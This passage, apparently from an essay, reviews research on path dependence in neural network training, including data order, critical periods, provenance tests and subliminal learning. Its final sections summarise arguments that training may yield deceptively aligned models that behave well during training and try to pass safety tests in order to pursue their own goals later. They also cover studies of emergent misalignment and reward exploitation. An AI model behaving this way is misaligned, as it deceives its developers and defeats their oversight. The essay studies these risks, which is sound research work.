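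Mutlu also compared the two orders on average, after freezing the trained networks and fitting a new output layer to each network's activations with only 50 labeled images per digit. The A-B-C networks did better by about 0.5 percentage points on average and were ahead for 15 of the 20 seeds. If reversing the order only changed the results at random, each order should come out ahead about equally often, so this is some evidence of path dependence, though the effect is small. With 500 images per digit, the average difference was only 0.09 points and could easily have been chance.

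### Early deficits that last

Two older lines of research found much larger differences in average performance. A lasting average deficit is stronger evidence of path dependence than a difference within pairs. If early training only replaced one random outcome with another from the same distribution, some networks would end up better and others worse, but the average would stay the same. If the average is still lower after an identical final phase, early training must have changed the distribution.

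Achille, Rovere and Soatto based the experiment in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017) on an effect seen in animals. A kitten with one eye covered during a certain period of early life may never see properly with that eye. To imitate a cataract, the researchers shrank CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel photographs to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained an image classifier on these blurred pictures for a number of epochs and then on the sharp originals for 160 more.

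Networks that saw blurred pictures for longer than about the first 40 to 60 epochs never caught up with networks that saw only sharp ones. In the worst cases they made three times as many errors. That gap is far larger than the one caused by changing the random seed, which is usually a fraction of a percentage point on this dataset.

This experiment changed what the networks saw, but Achille and colleagues also ran one that changed only the timing. They moved a 40-epoch period of blur to different points in training. The blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it came much later. If the network had merely lacked time to repair the damage, late blur should have been worse than early blur.

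Networks that first trained on upside-down pictures, or with swapped labels, soon recovered with no lasting effect. Pure random noise did less harm than blur. The researchers suggest this is because a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blur that they contain no fine detail. Networks trained on blurred pictures came to rely mainly on their last layers, and if the blur lasted too long, this reliance hardly changed afterwards.

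A falling learning rate cannot fully explain the critical period, because Achille and colleagues also found one, though longer, with a constant rate. Their experiment shows that 160 epochs of ordinary training did not overcome the damage, which is weaker than their claim that no amount of additional training can.

Later research extended the finding to networks with two inputs, like a pair of eyes. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes networks that began training with one input blurred. After 180 epochs with both inputs sharp, their neurons still responded almost entirely to the input that had been sharp from the start. Deeper networks had more lasting damage. According to *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), critical periods occur even without nonlinear neurons, if the network has several layers. The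 two inputs compete to supply each feature, so an early disadvantage can affect everything the network learns. The weights of successive layers multiply one another, as in the factorization problem, so linear regression's guarantee that order has no lasting effect does not apply.

### Training on half the data first

Early training can do harm even when nothing is wrong with the data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a dataset until the networks stopped improving, and then on all of it. This is called a *warm start*. A company that receives new data every day might hope to save time by continuing to train yesterday's network. Ash and Adams also trained networks on the full dataset from random initial weights. Both kinds of network classified the training images equally well, but the warm-started ones often did worse on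 new images.

| Network, trained with Adam | CIFAR-10, random start / warm start | CIFAR-100, random start / warm start | SVHN (house numbers), random start / warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.0% / 74.4% | 41.4% / 35.0% | 93.6% / 93.5% |
| Three-layer network | 39.4% / 36.1% | 11.6% / 9.9% | 76.7% / 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | 33.8% / 33.3% | 10.2% / 9.9% | 22.4% / 22.2% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between the two groups was 3.6 percentage points, while runs within each group varied by less than 1 point, so the early phase shifted the whole distribution. Even a few epochs on half the data did some harm. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and only one basin, was barely affected.

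The warm-started networks had more training in total and had seen every example, so neither missing data nor too little training can explain the gap. Unlike the other networks, they had trained on half of the examples before seeing the rest. The gap shows path dependence on which training events occurred, rather than on the order of a fixed set of events.

### Undoing the effect of early training

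Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size in the later training, and some removed the warm-start deficit. But these networks took about as long to train as new ones, and their final weights had little correlation with those from the first phase, so they had apparently caught up by forgetting what they learned in that phase.

Ash and Adams found a faster method, called "shrink and perturb". Before the second phase, they multiplied all the weights by a factor below 1 and added a little random noise. Shrinking the weights mostly preserves a network's answers but makes it less confident. In a plain warm start, new examples produced much larger gradients than familiar ones. After shrinking and perturbing, the two groups' gradients were similar in size, and the network generalized about as well as one trained from scratch.

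Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, achieved a similar result by changing the step size. Weights often grow during training, so a step of the same size changes them proportionally less. The researchers kept the size of the weights fixed and raised the learning rate again when the new data arrived. They trained image classifiers for 70 epochs on 10, 50 or 100 percent of CIFAR-10, then for 70 more on all of it, with five seeds for each. All three groups ended with the same accuracy. Raising the learning rate worked less well when the size of the weights was not fixed.

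The same early training can therefore leave a clear deficit after one final phase and no visible effect after another, even if both final phases contain the same data. The theory of escape from basins predicts a similar dependence on the learning rate. Lyle and colleagues regard critical periods as another form of the same problem, but they tested their remedy on partial data rather than blurred images.

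### Optimizer, sampler and weights

In Mutlu's experiment, the weights carried the effect of the early phases into the final one. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis distinguish the weights from two other carriers of what they call training memory: the optimizer's buffers and the sampler, which chooses the next examples. Each keeps information for a different length of time.

An optimizer's memory can be strong but is usually short. Suppose a network trains with momentum, first on batch A and then on batch B, and ignore the curvature of the loss. A's gradient has already moved the weights twice by the time B's has moved them once. If $n$ is the total number of steps since the start of this pair, including any later steps on other batches, the two orders differ by

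$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx-\eta\,\beta^{\,n-1}(g_A-g_B)$$

Without momentum, the difference would be proportional to $\eta^2$, which is usually much smaller. But the factor $\beta^{n-1}$ halves about every 7 steps when $\beta=0.9$. Each gradient eventually contributes the same total amount in either order.

*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) derives the same dependence on $\eta$ rather than $\eta^2$ for optimizers whose internal state advances with every step. It cites measurements in which momentum increased sensitivity to order and resetting the optimizer removed most of that sensitivity. The optimizer's memory also makes the effect of order harder to predict. The order-difference formula that Sweeney uses for such predictions leaves out the optimizer's buffers. After 20 steps under AdamW, a variant of Adam, the formula identified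 the better of two orders only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The sampler's memory typically lasts for one epoch. In ordinary shuffling, the sampler shows each example once per epoch, so it must track which examples are left until it draws a new order for the next epoch. Information in the weights has no fixed lifetime. How long it lasts depends on the shape of the loss and on later training.

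To separate the carriers, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose copying the complete state of a run and changing one carrier in one of the copies, for instance by clearing its buffers. Both copies train on identical batches for a short period, typically one or two half-lives of the memory being tested, and then continue normally. The experimenter compares them at the end of the short period and again at the end of training to see whether any early difference has faded.

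### The same order in every epoch

A sampler's choices depend on its earlier choices for much longer if it repeats the same order in every epoch. LeDoux found that repeating the order can determine whether a network generalizes at all. He trained four two-layer transformers on addition modulo 9,973, using 300,000 pairs of numbers, or about 0.3 percent of all possible pairs. The networks had the same initial weights, data and settings, but were trained on the examples in different orders.

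| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs | Epochs of training |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder on division by 99, the same in every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random order, the same in every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random order in every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer, the same in every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

The order also influenced the mechanism. Such networks place the numbers on circles, and a *frequency* is the number of times the sequence of numbers goes around one of them. With the first order in the table, the strongest frequency in the layer that represents the input numbers was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. Each of the six seeds LeDoux tried gave different initial weights and a different set of training pairs, but the strongest frequency was 101 for all of them, so it came from the order of the examples and not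 from any single example.

Five of the six seeds generalized within 700 epochs with this order, and all six did with the repeated random order. LeDoux tried only one seed for each of the other two orders. The contrast also depended on data being scarce. In a smaller problem, with 26.5 percent of all pairs modulo 97, reshuffling every epoch also worked, and repeating the order made learning only about 20 percent faster.

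Each network kept its own order to the end of training, with no common final phase. The experiment therefore shows that an order can have a very large effect while it is in use, but doesn't show that the effect would last after the order changed. One could test this by switching the successful networks to ordinary shuffling and checking whether the frequency of 101 remains.

### Data order in language model pretraining

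Experiments on language models also often lack a common final phase. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens. They used the same text samples either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: how common the words are, how early in life people learn them, or how varied the verbs are. They also trained models with a billion weights on the random and verb-sorted orders.

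The models went through the same broad training stages in every order, though the time they spent in each stage varied. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy in a small model, but sorting in the opposite direction lost much of this gain. Differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. The sorted runs ended on different kinds of text. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, put much of the computer code early and much of the general web text late. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore reflect the text the models were trained on last.

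*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tests the effect of data order separately from the effect of data selection. The researchers first trained a model on text in sorted order. They then took the text it had been trained on up to its best checkpoint, shuffled it, and trained a new model on it. The new model did better than one trained on a random sample, but not as well as the one trained in sorted order. The order itself therefore helped, though this comparison does not show whether the benefit would last through further training on the same data.

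Two experiments did include a common final phase. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. In the first half of training, some models trained on English and others on computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, each model trained on three batches of English for every batch of the other material. At all three sizes, the models that started with English ended with a lower loss on English.

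This difference lasted through a second phase as long as the first, but order was not the only thing that differed between the models. The billion-weight models that started with English were trained on about 1.2 billion bytes of it in total, and the others on about 0.5 billion. Harwani and Zheng consider each phase long enough for the models to have largely stopped improving. But these are small amounts of text for a model of that size, so some of the gap may come from training on less English.

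Their experiments with small image classifiers are more convincing, because the final phase was four times as long as the first. Some networks were first trained on images with random labels, and others on images with correct labels. Narrow networks that began with random labels were still less accurate at the end, but in wide networks the gap almost disappeared. By then the narrow networks had forgotten most of the random labels, so early training affected what they could learn even after most of its direct results were gone. They also reused more of the neurons that had responded most strongly in the first phase. Harwani and Zheng suggest that wide networks can use other neurons instead.

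An order effect can also fade quickly. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, trained copies of Qwen-3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on two kinds of text in opposite orders. In 18 of 20 runs, the difference between the copies' weights initially pointed in the direction that the order-difference formula predicts. Both copies then took 16 identical steps on a third kind of text, while Sweeney tracked how much of the difference still lay in that direction. The median share that remained was 27 percent after four steps, 14 percent after eight and 7 percent after 16.

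This result could be consistent with Mutlu's, even though the difference there lasted for 50,000 updates. Mutlu reversed whole phases of training and measured any difference in the activations, while Sweeney reversed much shorter stretches and measured the difference along a single direction in weight space. Two copies could lose their difference along that direction while growing further apart in others, so Sweeney's result shows only that this one difference faded.

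### The order of fine-tuning stages

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model in several further stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate written answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. *SRFT* (2025) reports large gains in reasoning when reinforcement learning came second, but not when supervised fine-tuning did. After reinforcement learning, the model seemed less able to learn from written answers. The randomness of its outputs stopped changing after about 90 steps of supervised fine-tuning. Since the two orders ended with different stages, the result does not show whether the first stage had a lasting effect or the last stage mattered more.

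A common final phase would not fully solve this problem. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training material, so earlier stages change what it trains on later, and two models can see different data under the same procedure. Sweeney avoided this in a small experiment by recording a set of model outputs in advance and using it for both orders, but ordinary reinforcement learning does not use a fixed set of outputs.

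*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning with models that had gone through *on-policy distillation*, where a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. The researchers chose checkpoints of the two kinds with equal accuracy and gave both the same kind of reinforcement learning as the last stage. The two kinds of model responded very differently to it, so the earlier stages had left differences that the accuracy score did not reflect.

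## Traces of training history in finished models

Researchers can also look for traces of training history in a single finished model, without repeating any training. Beatty's marble at the bottom of a bowl carries no trace of where it started, so a model with such traces retains more information about its past than the marble does. The traces are much weaker evidence about whether the model would have behaved differently with another past.

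### The order of the training data

Language models memorize some of their training text, and they retain recent text better than older text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether a model descends from a particular training run. (A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has reused after erasing the earlier writing.)

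The tester needs to know the order in which the original run went through its data. For each text in a large sample, the tester records when the run used it and the logarithm of the probability that the suspect model gives it. The next step is to calculate the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists. If the original developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect model has no connection to the run, any correlation is due to chance. With $n$ texts,

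$$t \approx \rho\sqrt{n}$$

gives the number of standard deviations by which the correlation exceeds zero. The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 among 1,000 texts is worthless as evidence, because chance alone produces one at least that large 38 percent of the time. Among a million texts, that probability is about $10^{-23}$.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, wherever they appear in the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues remove much of this variation by subtracting the log-probability that an unrelated model gives to the same text, which lets them use about a tenth as many texts.

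Researchers tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo models for a correlation with the order of the original run's training data. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a correlation by chance was at most $10^{-8}$. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting text. Those models did descend from the run, so their weak results reflect the limits of the test. In an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model, which seems to have been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one stated.

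Because the shuffle is random, a text's position in the order is unrelated to its content, so the correlation shows that position itself affects probability. On average, a text ends up slightly more probable if it comes late than if it comes early. A different shuffle would mostly change which texts get this small advantage. The test gives no reason to expect a different score or different answers to ordinary questions.

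### When a model learned something

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for traces of training order in a model's activations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on questions about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string so the model could not use what it had already learned about the person. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another, for five epochs each.

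Afterward, the researchers asked the model a new kind of question about each person, such as what the random string meant, and recorded the activations. They averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto a suitable plane, where they lay roughly on a straight line, in the order the model had trained on the groups. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for people not used to train the probe. Accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, if the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start.

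A group's position on the line mainly reflects how recently the model trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on one of the groups again as a seventh stage, its average moved to the most recent end. Training on a group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved its average in that direction.

They then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all the groups mixed together, much like the common final phase of an order experiment. In this phase the model saw each question six times as often as it had in the group's own stage. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, with most of the decline in the first few epochs. Desmond measures path dependence by mutual information. Assuming equal errors for both groups, 63 percent accuracy corresponds to about 0.05 bits per person, compared with 0.53 bits at 90 percent. Most of the readable information was therefore gone. What remained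 can't simply reflect how recently the model had seen each group, because by then it had seen them all equally recently.

A second, weaker trace disappeared completely after mixed training. Before that, when two stages covered the same people but with different questions, a probe could identify with about 60 percent accuracy which stage had contained a particular question.

Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence did not explain the main result. It is less clear whether the information affects the model's behavior. With further fine-tuning, a model trained on two groups learned to report which stage a person came from, with about 80 percent accuracy on people left out of that fine-tuning. This shows that the model can learn to use the information, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use it without such training.

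### Common starting weights

Other tests check whether two models started from the same weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compare the weights of two models with the same architecture, relying on the arbitrary numbering of neurons. Random initialization and the usual training methods treat all the neurons in a layer alike. So if two models started from unrelated weights, neuron 1 in a layer of the first model is no more likely to resemble neuron 1 in the same layer of the second than any other neuron in that layer.

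The test pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best match overall. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely. Even in a layer of ten neurons, the chance that every neuron would pair with the one that has the same number is 1 in 3,628,800.

Zhu and colleagues applied this test to 21 models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Among the 210 possible pairs, it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after the split, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Comparing outputs worked less well. CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than the original Llama did, even though the original Llama had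 started from separate weights.

Anyone can defeat the simple test by renumbering a model's neurons, which leaves its function unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which pairs one model's neurons with the other's twice, using two different sets of values that any renumbering must rearrange in the same way. If the two pairings agree, the models are probably related. This test still worked after renumbering, so two models that fail the first test may still share an origin.

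All of the related pairs shared a *pretrained* ancestor, so these results do not show how much of the random initial weights survives pretraining. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a clear trace of the initial weights in one place. A Pythia model stores a list of weights for each token in a table, and the table has some spare rows that correspond to no token in the data. These rows receive no gradient, and the penalty on large weights only shrinks them, so their direction stayed the same to within rounding error from the first training step to the last. This trace has no effect on how the model processes text, because the rows are never used.

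The spare rows helped uncover a mistake. EleutherAI, which made Pythia, had released three models with 160 million weights that were supposed to differ from the original only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues found that by step 1 all three had exactly the original's weights, apparently because something had reset them, but Adam's buffers still held a gradient computed from the discarded weights. By the end of training, the three models were about as far from the original as models trained with a different data order. The mistake had accidentally created a perturbation experiment, although rounding differences may also have contributed to the divergence. It also undermines any study that used these models to separate the effects of initial weights and data order, which may include the source of the tentative finding that data order matters more.

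### Subliminal learning

A shared starting point can also affect what one model learns from another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter instructs the teacher to love cats, has it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and filters out any output that contains anything but numbers. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of these lists. In successful experiments, it then names cats as its favorite animal much more often than before.

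Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models that started from different weights, and they proved a theorem that suggests why. As Tang and colleagues summarize the theorem, if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, training on the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move the student in a direction aligned with the teacher.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through an idealized single step in which the teacher and student start with the same weights, so their outputs respond to the weights in the same way. Suppose learning to love cats raised one of the teacher's weights by 0.1, which lowered an unrelated output by 0.05. To match the teacher, gradient descent has to lower the student's output too. If the student's output responds to this weight as the teacher's did, the step will raise the weight, which also moves the student toward loving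 cats. In a student with different starting weights, raising the weight might increase the output, and the same training would then lower the weight.

Some later experiments also indicate that the two models must be related. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers made a student from the same base model better at counting letters. A student from a different base model scored 9.5 percent on letter counting, against 9.3 percent for its control, although it reached 80.9 percent when trained on the task directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction.

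But *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found transfer between small digit classifiers without closely matched initial weights, as long as their output layers were compatible. Tang and colleagues tested language models that shared the initial weights, the data, both or neither. The table gives the percentage of students that, after training, assigned the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students in percentage points. "Data" means the data order for Pythia and the choice of training text for OLMo.

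| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia, 160 million weights | OLMo, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97%, up 35.3 points | 86%, up 9.6 points |
| Initial weights only | 47%, up 6.0 points | 37%, up 2.1 points |
| Data only | 16%, up 1.9 points | 48%, up 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, up 0.8 points | 37%, up 2.5 points |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, but it was by far the strongest within the same model. In Pythia, sharing only the initial weights also helped, so something from the random start survived pretraining and affected how the models responded to later training. The spare rows could not have this effect. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights was no better than sharing neither. Even in Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

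Tang and colleagues also retrained the Pythia model with the same initial weights and data order, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. Transfer between the original and this copy was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders.

What carries the trait is still unclear. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They conclude that accidental connections in the weights, rather than meaningful associations between animals and numbers, play a large part in the transfer. Since they added the noise after pretraining, these connections need not date from the initial weights.

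The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in 13 percent when the test left them out, compared with a baseline of 9 percent. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after changing the optimizer, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found it with a different way of giving the teacher its trait. The earlier failure may therefore have come from the training settings.

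### From trace to dependence

Dependence on the past and a surviving trace of it can occur separately, as the factorization problem shows. With very small steps, the final weights preserve the starting value of $u^2-v^2$, which has no effect on the learned function. After a long chaotic phase at a learning rate of 2, the start determines which solution a run settles at, but one can infer almost nothing about the start from that solution.

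To find out whether a model uses a trace, an experimenter has to alter the trace, for instance by removing the recency direction from the activations of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model, and check whether the model's answers change. Even if they changed, finding out how the model would have turned out with another order of training would require new training runs, because a different order might have led to the same answers by another route.

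A trace is also weak evidence of whether the outcome was likely. Twenty texts can be arranged in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, so the exact order used in any real training run was extremely improbable. A test can detect that order even though almost any other might have produced a model with the same abilities.

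## Path dependence in arguments about AI alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A model's behavior in training may not reveal whether they have succeeded, so some researchers have tried to predict what kind of model training will produce by reasoning about how training works. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) made path dependence central to that prediction.

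### Hubinger's two scenarios

A model is *deceptively aligned* if it has a goal of its own and behaves well in training only because it expects this to help it reach that goal later. During training, it acts exactly like a model that shares its developers' aims.

Since the two behave the same in training, Hubinger asks which one gradient descent would tend to find. A simpler case is a classifier trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. It could sort the examples perfectly by either color or shape, but networks consistently learn color.

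Hubinger considered two scenarios. With *high path dependence*, runs can end in very different models, and one has to reason about the order in which a model's abilities and goals form. With *low path dependence*, similar runs reach much the same simple solution, so one can ignore the path and ask which solution is simplest. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but regarded the scenarios as two ends of a range.

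The evidence for high path dependence included McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, which scored similarly on the standard test but very differently on HANS. Only the seed differed between those runs, so they show that the outcome was unpredictable, but not that some early event made one outcome more probable. The evidence for low path dependence included *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later switches to an exact general solution. That evidence looks weaker now, since LeDoux's networks learned modular addition under some data orders and failed under others.

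### If the order of learning matters

In both scenarios, Hubinger assumes training is so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Suppose they want a game-playing agent to collect a gold coin. If the coin always lies at the right edge of the screen, the agent may just learn to go right. The developers can fix this by moving the coin, and enough such fixes will eliminate every agent that misunderstands the task.

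Models that understand the training objective may comply with it for different reasons. An *internally aligned* model has exactly the intended goal. A *corrigibly aligned* model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it. A *deceptively aligned* model has a different goal.

Hubinger supposes that early in training a model has only *proxies*, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right. For the model to end up internally aligned, its proxies would have to become perfect before it learned that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely because each refinement of a proxy improves performance less than the one before, and gradient descent is also improving the model's knowledge of the world, including how people train models.

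The model will then contain more information about the intended goal than its proxies reflect, and any change that uses this information will improve its performance. One such change replaces the proxies with a pointer to whatever the developers want, which makes the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer has to be exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a human raised it. Correcting all such errors would take many steps.

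Another change turns the proxies into long-term goals. A model with the long-term goal of collecting gold coins can serve that goal by doing whatever training rewards now and collecting coins later. Hubinger argues that this change is much shorter and immediately improves performance. Afterward, the model performs equally well whatever its long-term goal is, so gradient descent stops correcting the goal.

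This argument depends on the order of events, but it doesn't imply that runs will vary much. Hubinger expects the model in nearly every run to learn about training before its proxies are perfect. In Wong's terms, deceptive alignment would then have a high trajectory propensity, even if reversing the order would have prevented it.

### If only the solution matters

For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares how much information is needed to specify each model's goal in its weights. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan. An internally aligned model also needs a full specification of the intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs an exact pointer to it. A deceptively aligned model can have any long-term goal, however simple, and this advantage grows with the complexity of the intended goal. There are also far more long-term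 goals than ways of wanting exactly what the developers want.

The one disadvantage of deceptive models is that they are slower, because they have to work out that compliance serves their goal before they comply. Hubinger doubts that developers could exploit this, because networks only just large enough to fit their training data tend to do worst on new examples.

Critics of counting arguments reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalize, since far more functions fit the training examples but fail on new ones than succeed on both. Hubinger's comparison of the simplest goals partly avoids this objection. But the comparison requires knowing what is simple for gradient descent, and Hubinger grants that training has other tendencies that nobody understands well.

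An audience member also asked why a model that only predicts text would ever learn about its own training. Hubinger expected this to happen eventually but could not say when, and guessed that pretraining alone would not produce deception because prediction is such a simple goal. He also conceded that there may be other routes to each kind of model, and that real models will probably be a mixture. Of the two arguments, the high-path-dependence one seems to me more open to doubt, because it compares the lengths of imagined routes that no experiment has measured.

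### A definition that combines three senses

In a companion piece, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) called training path dependent to the extent that a model's behavior depends on "the details of the training process" and on how training unfolds. These details include the seed, the learning rate and the order of the training stages. The definition therefore covers unpredictability, causal dependence and path dependence in the narrower sense.

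Their list of eight related properties mixes the three ideas. Two of the properties are how much models from different seeds vary (unpredictability) and how much a slight change of setup alters the final model (causal dependence, or sensitivity if the change is tiny enough). Two more are whether early interventions have lasting effects and whether structures learned early survive (path dependence, provided that later training is the same). The other four are whether outcomes fall into distinct clusters, whether those clusters are stable, whether one can predict the finished model from a half-trained one, and whether one can tell which solution training will reach without tracing it step by step.

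Hebbar and Hubinger knew that these properties might vary separately, but they guessed that a "general factor of path dependence" connects them. Two examples count against a strong connection. Factorization at a learning rate of 2 is extremely sensitive to its starting point but not path dependent in the long run. Early training on blurred photographs, by contrast, lowered accuracy far more than changing the seed normally does.

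### What each sense would mean for safety work

Suppose that 5 percent of seeds lead to a model with some dangerous property, and that nothing a developer can adjust changes this share. A laboratory that trains and tests ten models has a 60 percent chance of finding no dangerous one, and the eleventh may still be dangerous. It therefore has to test every model it intends to release. Intervening early in a run gives little control, because it only produces another random outcome with the same 5 percent risk. The laboratory could train several models and keep a safe one, but it would need a test that detects the dangerous ones, and a deceptively aligned model would try to pass it.

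If the property depends instead on causes developers can set, such as the data or the learning rate, they can prevent it once they know the cause. But Hebbar and Hubinger point out that laboratories might then have to copy one another's procedures very exactly to get the same result. Some causes are also too small to be useful. For example, nobody can choose a safe value for the last digit of a weight without running the training to see what happens.

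If early stages of training permanently change the odds, the timing of safety training matters. Developers might also be able to inspect a model halfway through training, while it is still too simple to hide anything, and expect the findings to hold at the end. Hebbar and Hubinger count this as an advantage of high path dependence, but it requires properties to persist within a run, which variation between seeds does not guarantee. They also sketch a case where a component that forms late in training destroys the safety properties found in an earlier inspection.

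In the comments on the piece, one reader doubted that a single answer would hold for all of machine learning, since some training processes may be path dependent and others not. A coauthor agreed, and added that developers could try to change whether a process is path dependent. Another reader expected reinforcement learning to be the main source of path dependence relevant to safety, because a model's behavior influences the data it trains on later. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text has no such feedback loop. An agent that happens to find a loophole early will be rewarded for using it, use it more often, and so train on more examples of it. This resembles the Polya urn, where drawing a maroon ball makes the next draw more likely to be maroon.

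### Emergent misalignment across seeds

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how contingent some visible forms of bad behavior are, though they can't settle whether training produces deceptive alignment. One such behavior is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, it began to express harmful views on unrelated subjects.

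Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Each trained model completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code model scored than the secure-code model, for every open model with a statistically significant gap on at least one seed.

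| Model | Weights | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned on both seeds, and three did so on just one. This count exaggerates the role of the seed, because nearly equal gaps can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Llama's gap of 0.99 on seed 100 was not significant, while Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 was. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. Llama's gap doubled from one seed to the other and Qwen3-30B-Base's tripled, so the severity of misalignment does seem unpredictable from the recipe, although two seeds are too few to tell how widely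 it varies.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned several copies of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time. Copies trained on the same kind of code presented as teaching material did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, although this presentation had largely prevented misalignment in GPT-4o. Each run had 400 answers, so the lowest and highest rates for insecure code represent about 7 and 21 misaligned answers, and some of the spread is sampling error.

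Asking a model more questions reduces that error, but it doesn't reveal how other seeds would have turned out. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies models that learned to exploit flawed rewards, notes this limit of its own error bars and repeats its main comparisons counting each run as a single result. With five runs in each of two groups, there are 252 ways to divide the ten results, so even a perfect separation gives a p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008. With three runs in each group, there are only 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 and the comparison can't pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

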